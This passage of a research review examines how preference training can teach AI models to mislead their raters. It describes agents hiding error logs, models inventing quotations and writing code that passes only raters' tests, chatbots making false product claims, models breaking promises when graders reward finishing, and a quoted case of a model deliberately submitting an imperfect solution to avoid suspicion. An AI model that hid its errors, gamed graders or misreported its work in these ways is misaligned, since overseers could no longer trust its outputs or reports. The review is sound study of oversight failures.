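The effect on training also depends on how likely CUDA is to install. In the first pair of columns in the table below, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the raters' suspicion is 50%. In the second pair, the chance is 10% and the suspicion is 90%.

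| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (even chance) | How it looks | True value (10% chance) | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has an even chance of success, the agent should try it and show any errors, but hiding them looks one point better to raters. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 1.5. More suspicious raters would solve the problem here, because the honest policy also looks best to raters who put the chance of hidden errors above 83%.

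When the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers. But raters who are 90% suspicious underrate stopping by 5.4 points, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent tries an installation that will probably fail so that raters can see in the log that it has hidden nothing. Less suspicious raters would not help, because the agent would go back to hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion leads to the right policy if the chance of success is above zero but below one third. Trying the installation with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping, while a success earns visible credit.

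A second example has the opposite ambiguity. The agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so an empty log can mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. A verbose mode reports success, but it produces a long log that the user doesn't want to read. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points in default mode and 4 in verbose mode, a failed one loses 1 point in either mode, and the chance of success is 50%. Then the default mode is worth 2 points on average, the verbose mode is worth 1.5, and skipping NumPy is worth 0.

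If raters think a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, skipping NumPy looks best, because the agent gets credit for work it never attempted. If they think the chance is lower, verbose installation looks best. Quiet installation is the best policy but never looks best, because it leaves the same log as skipping when it succeeds and an error when it fails.

### Accurate beliefs can still mislead training

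A rater's level of suspicion can be accurate for the policy that produced the training data and still be badly wrong for the policy that training creates, so the raters in these examples need not have started with the wrong level.

Suppose that under the reference policy one drivers-only log in ten hides a failure, and that raters know this. With $r = 1$ they score every drivers-only log at 0.4. They underrate the nine that hide nothing by 0.6 each and overrate the one that hides a failure by 5.4, so their average bias on these logs is zero. Training then favors hiding errors, because doing so raises the score from −4 to 0.4. The new policy always tries CUDA and always hides failures, so every drivers-only log it produces hides one. If the raters' beliefs have not changed, they now overrate all of these logs by 5.4.

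A pessimistic algorithm would not prevent this, because the original data may contain enough drivers-only logs to estimate the score of 0.4 with little uncertainty. New comparisons may not help either, because the new logs look exactly like the old ones. They would help if the raters also learned that the agent's behavior had changed, since their suspicion might then rise above 83%.

Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case of raters who know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly about it. Such raters give every policy its true average value, even if they see none of its work, because they can work out what the policy would do. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that accurate rating depends on how well the rater's beliefs match the current policy, which training keeps changing.

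### What remains ambiguous when the beliefs are known

The algorithm's false assumption that raters see everything causes part of the problem. Suppose instead that the developer knows exactly what raters see and what they believe when they see it, and has unlimited comparisons. The developer can then try to infer the values of the runs from the raters' scores for the logs those runs produced.

Lang and colleagues prove how far this can go. They take the quality of a run to be the sum of rewards for the states it passes through. A candidate $\tilde r$ then predicts exactly the same choices as the true quality $r^*$ if and only if

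$$\tilde r(s) = r^*(s) + \delta(s) + \text{constant}$$

where $\delta$ is also a sum of rewards for states, and averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. The set of all such $\delta$ is called the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine true quality up to a constant. Otherwise some differences in value leave no trace in the choices, which is the two-world argument again, now arising from what the rater cannot see.

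The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose raters believe that 20% of these logs come from the error-hiding command. Raising the value of success with that command by 8 points and lowering the value of ordinary success by 2 leaves the log's average value unchanged, because $0.2 \times 8 = 0.8 \times 2$, so no comparison can rule out the altered values. With those values and an even chance of success, hiding errors has an expected value of 7 points and showing them 2.5. Even a developer who understood the raters perfectly could therefore train an agent to hide its errors.

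There is no such ambiguity in the NumPy example, although it also contains a log with two possible meanings. Because rewards add up over states, the value of installing Python and then stopping can be calculated from three runs whose logs are unambiguous:

$$\text{Python only} = \text{Python, then failed NumPy} - \text{failed NumPy alone} + \text{nothing}$$

If raters think there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, they add 0.5 points to its score. This is 10% of the 5 points that a successful installation is truly worth.

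A developer would know the raters' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs produces only a small error in the inferred values. The bound on the error in the values is proportional to the error in the beliefs, but it also contains a factor that becomes large when the observations barely distinguish between values. In the NumPy example, a developer who assumed 11% instead of 10% would value success at 4.5 points instead of 5. If raters believed 1% and the developer assumed 2%, the estimate would be 2.5 points, half the true value.

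### Training with a model of the rater's view

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on both installation tasks with a simulated rater. They gave the algorithm the exact probability of each choice for every pair of runs, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy under the fitted rewards. One version assumed the rater saw everything, while the other used the rater's actual beliefs. They repeated the training ten times for each setting and always got the same policy.

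| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about the ambiguous log | Policy if training ignores beliefs | Policy if training models beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try and show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
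| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the rater's view led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while ignoring it never did. One of the three, the second CUDA case, was luck, because the ambiguity was still there and the fitted rewards happened to favour stopping. In the first CUDA case, the same ambiguity led to the wrong policy.

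The experiments confirm the algebra when the developer knows the raters' beliefs exactly, so they don't show that anyone could measure the beliefs of real people. The next section covers experiments with human raters, which test the more basic claim that training on limited judgments teaches models to mislead.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge work by a limited number of features, such as whether a program is correct and how readable it is. This is more realistic than assuming that raters form a probability distribution over every possible state of a computer, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge nobody does. Each run has a true strength for each feature, and the rater forms beliefs about these strengths from an observation. These beliefs may be wrong. The rater's score is the sum of the believed strengths,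 each multiplied by a fixed weight. In the basic version of the theory, the developer sees these scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

For example, suppose a rater scores two programs, and the developer knows both the true features and what the rater believes about them:

| Program | Truly correct | Believed correct | Readable | Rater's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
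| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

From Y's score, the developer can infer that correctness is worth 3 points, since half of 3 is 1.5. From X's score, the developer can then infer that readability is worth 1. Applying these values to the true features puts Y ahead, so the developer has recovered what the rater really wants even though the rater mistakenly preferred X.

This works because the rater's beliefs about the two features vary separately. If the rater believed that every program was as correct as it was readable, the scores would determine only the sum of the two values. Values of 3 and 1 would fit as well as 1 and 3, and the second pair would put X ahead. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every run's true feature strengths can be written as a weighted sum of raters' beliefs about feature strengths across the observations.

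The method is hard to apply because the developer needs a list of the features that matter to raters, a way to find each feature's true strength in any run, and a way to predict what raters will believe. If one of the features is correctness, the developer must already be able to tell correct work from incorrect work. The raters then contribute only information about how much correctness matters compared with the other features, which is useful but was not the hardest part of the problem.

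Developers also can't check the belief model from the labels alone. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. A developer who knows that the raters thought the hand had grasped the ball can reward grasping instead. But raters who saw correctly and liked that position would have given the same approval. The right explanation is obvious for a robot hand, but it may not be for a long mathematical proof.

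Lang and Forré try to relax these requirements. They show that the developer's belief model need not match the raters' real one, provided that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the real one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. One way to meet these conditions is to use features that a linear map can translate into the raters' features, consistently with the raters' beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest getting such features from foundation models, the large pretrained models behind chatbots, because other researchers have found linear maps from a language model's internal activity to concepts that people recognise. The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on the foundation model representing both what is true and what raters would believe.

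### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

In October 2026 Google described an accident that resembles the hidden error message. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Anca Dragan also co-authored Lang's 2024 paper.

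Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often its reasoning used the relevant terms would have seen a large improvement while its conduct was getting worse.

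This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable Google run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which can become more common during training for other reasons.

In Lang and colleagues' terms, the shortcut is part of the run and the written reasoning is part of the observation. A penalty that responds only to visible signs treats their absence as evidence that the model took no shortcut, like a rater who never suspects that an empty log hides a failure. In the installation example, hiding a failure from such a rater always benefits the model. The outcome also looks like deceptive inflation, since the model's conduct appeared better than it was.

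The judge in Google's run, however, was an automated penalty, not a person forming beliefs about what had happened, so the run is not evidence about how suspicious human raters are or how they interpret missing information. The run also differed in what the judge observed. Lang and colleagues assume that what raters see depends only on the state of the environment, and they deliberately exclude systems that describe their own actions, as written reasoning does. The agent in their example has to run a different command to keep an error out of the log, whereas a model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning without changing anything else it does.

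## Experiments on models that convince raters without being correct

Unlike Lang and colleagues, who simulated their raters, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired people for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning, asked the raters to judge the models' answers, and compared the verdicts with known correct answers. After training, the models were much better at getting wrong answers accepted but hardly any better at the tasks.

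The experiment measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training, with raters who had played no part in the training. This makes it worth studying closely, even though its models are tiny by 2026 standards, at seven billion parameters each, and other researchers later found serious faults in part of the experiment.

### How the experiment worked

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a dataset about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the unit tests for its problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average, each of which ran the program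 on one input and checked the output.

The researchers used three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. These verdicts came from an earlier study without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

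The programming reward is only a stand-in for a human rater, though a fairly good one. It correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and 0.49 between raters' verdicts and true correctness.

For the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They stated how confident they were that it was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

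| Reward used in training | Change in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only the roughly 100 questions in each setting that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise means that wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing.

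With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. They probably also accepted correct answers less often. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself have raised approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only six.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters did not cause the result. The programming result is based on only ten people, however, and just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

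### What the trained models did differently

On reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. When asked about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, it defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic estimates. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued for one side throughout. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed.

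In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater had written, whereas the earlier version's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On one problem, only the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of unit tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Raters who could not follow a program had to rely on their tests. They also tended to look for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

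### Effort, training on correct answers, and a failed detector

The raters tried at least as hard with the trained model's answers. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and had people judge answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On reading questions, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, because the training did not reward good arguments, and many raters chose "unsure". This comparison is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement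 learning itself. A developer who relied on approval would have preferred the model trained on the flawed reward to the one that had learned to be right more often.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar detector on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That detector ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. An improved version did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

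One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two modes of behavior, and the switch leaves a detectable trace. A model that writes a wrong program without representing it as wrong may leave no such trace. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What the models and reward models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reading task was nearly impossible for the model. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer in 88.6% of the training examples. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could not distinguish true arguments from ones that were only plausible.

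A model in this position can learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

They object that the paper mentions neither restriction, although it describes its method as a standard pipeline. The objection is slightly unfair in the case of the reward model, because a table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the model's inputs and the passage is not among them. But few readers would notice this, and the missing passage matters a great deal to the paper's claim that misleading behaviour emerges without anyone setting up the conditions for it.

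Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 because it can read longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. The learned reward also rose, so in this run the model got higher reward by being right more often.

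Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of restricting the reward model, since a hurried person may well judge an argument without checking the source, but a weak one for hiding the passage from the model being trained. A developer would normally want that model to have the information it needs, and it cannot favour the correct answer if it has no way to find it.

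This criticism is limited, however, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. If false positive rates had risen as they did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, then of every 100 answers, raters would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training (51 × 0.467) and 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702). Users would see slightly fewer accepted errors, but the remaining errors would be much harder to spot.

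Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and prompts with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed near chance. Because they defined reward hacking as rising reward with *falling* accuracy, they concluded that it had disappeared. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. A run with flat accuracy does not contradict that finding unless people also judge the answers.

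The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so this result stands for now, though it depends on only ten raters.

### Estimation error or label bias?

If a model exploits only the reward model's mistakes, people who read its answers should notice that something is wrong. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from the trained models, so reward-model error cannot explain the whole effect. The models had found answers that people themselves overvalued, which is label bias.

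The usual remedy for poor coverage is to collect new labels on the trained model's own answers. Wen and colleagues in effect did this when they asked raters to judge their model's answers. With the task-specific reward, 58.5% of the verdicts were wrong, so adding them to the training data would have improved coverage but given the developer a worse idea of which answers were correct.

The reading experiment also has a realizability problem, which is separate from label bias and from a shortage of data. Raters who can consult the passage judge an argument partly by what the passage says, so the reward implied by their labels depends on the passage. A reward model that never sees the passage cannot represent that reward, however many labels it learns from. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the damage would remain if the reward model had learned raters' preferences accurately.

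Wen and colleagues did not test a pessimistic method. In the reading task, a strong penalty for departing from the initial model would probably have prevented some of the more convincing errors, since that model's wrong arguments were easier to reject. In the programming task, the training reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, a fixed rule that the developer knew exactly. Because there was no uncertainty about the reward for a confidence set to capture, a pessimistic algorithm using only this rule would have acted just like a greedy one. However, the rule stood in for raters and was not learned from their labels, so the experiment is only a close analogue of training on biased labels.

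The time limits also affect how far the result generalises. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, but raters had three. Several people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the same questions, so a developer could have reduced this bias by paying raters for more time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits, and some errors might still fool raters with unlimited time.

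### When the model can see the truth

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advised simulated customers choosing between three products. The chatbot always had the information it needed, in a table of the products' true features that the customer could not see. In ordinary preference training, the customer rated the conversation before finding out whether the purchase was any good.

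The researchers measured the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

In the shopping task, with a seven-billion-parameter model, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real benefit fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the options had it, though neither did. Satisfaction and real benefit also diverged in tasks about restaurants and university courses.

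The chatbot could see which claims were true, and training still moved it towards false claims that pleased the customer. Ignorance therefore cannot explain this result, although it can explain the result of the reading experiment. The chatbot's behaviour is close to the deceptive inflation described in the previous section.

A language model played the customers and the judges during training, so the training results show the effects of an overly trusting judge but don't measure how trusting people are. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on ratings given after the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. With these ratings, satisfaction and real benefit rose together, and both improved in an online study with human participants. Approval and accuracy can therefore improve together during training when raters learn enough about the consequences before they judge.

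### Pleasing a grader and deceiving a person

A model can learn to mislead raters even if it has no representation of them, because convincing errors score well. But some newer models do reason about what is scoring them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how strongly such reasoning affects models' behaviour. They reported the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is usually an automatic process, such as a program that tests the model's code.

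Reward-seeking is hard to see, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically when both want the same thing. Telling the model in the prompt that the grader wants something different is unreliable, since the model may suspect a test. The researchers therefore changed its beliefs through further training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
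2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

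A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The opposing party is necessary because a model told only about the grader may infer that users want what the grader wants. In preliminary experiments without an opposing party, the method could not identify which party a model had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

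The experiments also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but cannot finish its work without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
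|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of its gap therefore comes from the other condition, in which the model became much more honest once it believed that honesty scored well. But the same model could stop being honest if it came to believe that nobody was grading honesty. The pattern repeated in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

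The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers knew in advance. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. The cheating model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points on short programming tasks, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap rose from 2 points to 15 for a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5. The method was less accurate for a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

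The increase during training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret.

None of this measures how well a model deceives people, because no human judged the outputs. When o3 breaks its promise, it misleads the supervisor in the task, but it expects credit for code that passes its tests, and the supervisor's false belief doesn't earn the reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rater approves because of the false belief. If a grader checked every step correctly, a reward-seeking model would gain no reward by misleading anyone about its work.

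The two problems would reinforce each other if a model that tracks its grader knew the grader was a fallible person. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that points this way, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

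### People judging the work of newer models

More recent human studies cover newer systems, and they mainly show how often people miss errors and what makes people more likely to miss them. They do not measure how ordinary preference training changes the rate at which people accept wrong answers.

Even expert raters can miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that assesses teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its assessments and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They noticed false statements somewhat more often (51%) than omissions (40%).

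Noticing an error often did not change the experts' own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's assessment contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The planted errors had not been through training that favours convincing errors, so experts might catch a smaller share of the errors made by a model optimised for their approval.

Explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had a stake in judging AI answers correctly. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The rate of false trust was very high when the explanation gave only points for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against.

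False trust here means the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* answers that people accept. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a user accepts 80 of the right answers and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. The false positive rate is 60%, but false trust is only about 7% (6 of 86). As models become more accurate, false trust can fall even while people get worse at spotting the remaining errors. A developer who wants to know whether raters can supervise a model therefore needs the false positive rate as well.

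Raters in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and reported being overwhelmed by checking. A rater who relies on any of these cues could reward the sort of invented evidence that Wen and colleagues' model produced.

A model's persuasive skill can help people as well as mislead them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose particular answers in a quiz with rewards, and it was more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade. People became more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training aimed at persuasion could make models substantially more persuasive. The effect of such training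 on people's accuracy depends on whether the reward also favours true claims.

Mathematics has unusually careful experts and an unusually clear standard of correctness. Even so, according to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), experienced mathematicians form a first impression of a proof from its "smell" before they check the individual steps. This first impression works reasonably well for human authors, because people with poor mathematical intuition tend to write proofs with visible faults. A model trained for approval could learn to remove those faults without correcting the underlying errors. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), says he is less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because its author aims at what is plausible instead of what is true.

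So far, the best-known AI proofs have not turned out to be convincing but wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of OpenAI's results in mathematics and theoretical computer science and found no confirmed substantive error that still stood. Much of the confidence in these results comes from formal versions that a computer can check step by step. How persuasive a proof sounds does not affect this check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended meaning of the original theorem.

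## Correcting biased labels with outside information

Few tasks can be checked as reliably as a computer can verify a proof. But a developer often knows something the labels don't contain, such as that raters tend to reward flattery, or what the correct answer was in a few hundred cases. The two-world argument implies that nobody can correct label bias without some information from outside the labels. Remedies differ in what the developer must know, and in whether that knowledge stays accurate once training has changed the model's answers.

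### A penalty for a known bias

Suppose the developer knows that raters favour agreement with users' false beliefs, and has a detector that recognises agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to training that stops agreement from rising. They consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such policy. The developer can reach it by ordinary training on a corrected reward, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every agreeing answer:

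$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is the training strength, and each $m$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the reference policy's answers of that kind.

In the earlier example, 20% of the reference policy's answers agreed with a false belief, and each scored one point higher than a correction. The ratio is then $e^{\eta}$, so the penalty is 1 at every training strength. The penalty keeps agreement at 20%, whereas without it agreement would rise to 65% at strength 2. It does not change how training ranks one correction against another, so the model still learns the raters' other preferences.

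The penalty can be positive even when corrections have the higher average reward. In the crude flattery example, the average gap was −0.09, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at strength 1 because training would promote the more appealing kind of flattery.

Shapira and colleagues' penalty only keeps agreement from rising above its old level, which can leave some of the rater bias in place. Suppose corrections are truly better by one point and raters overvalue agreement by two, so agreement leads by one. A penalty of 1 keeps agreement at 20%. Removing the whole bias would take a penalty of 2, and training at strength 2 would then cut agreement to about 3%. If the bias is too small to put agreement ahead, the formula gives no penalty, even though agreement remains more common than it would be with unbiased raters. To correct more of the bias than this penalty does, the developer has to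 know the bias's size as well as its direction.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. That average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a two-point gap in favour of agreement and the rest have no gap. At strength 1, a penalty of about 1.3 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement rises to 33% on the prompts with a gap and falls to 6% on the others.

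The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Penalising all agreement would also penalise the model for confirming true beliefs.

The detector is the other weak point. It might be a language model acting as judge, or a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against any such detector risks exploiting its errors, because answers can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, so that of the original 20% it sees 18% and misses 2%. With a penalty of 1 on the answers it catches:

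| Training strength | Agreement reported by the detector | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 16% | 29% |
| 4 | 9% | 61% |

A developer who used the same detector to check the result would conclude that the penalty was working better and better.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result makes the general approach plausible, but it does not show that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefit of preference training than a cruder one.

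### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

A perfect detector would still leave the biases it was not built to detect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to other biases when a developer penalises length, the most familiar bias of reward models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with reinforcement learning against a public reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version with four random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions for which each model also stated its confidence.

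| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the models became more confident and less often right, and their stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Checking only answer length and MMLU scores would not have revealed these problems.

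Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues explain the decline as a shift of optimization pressure from length to confidence. This is plausible, since a model trained to be brief will drop its caveats, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

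Length and sycophancy are also linked. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the trivia experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, and a correction that removes the length term. With normally distributed features, removing it changes the average quality of the trained policy's answers by

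$$-\,\eta \times \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{length},\, \text{quality})$$

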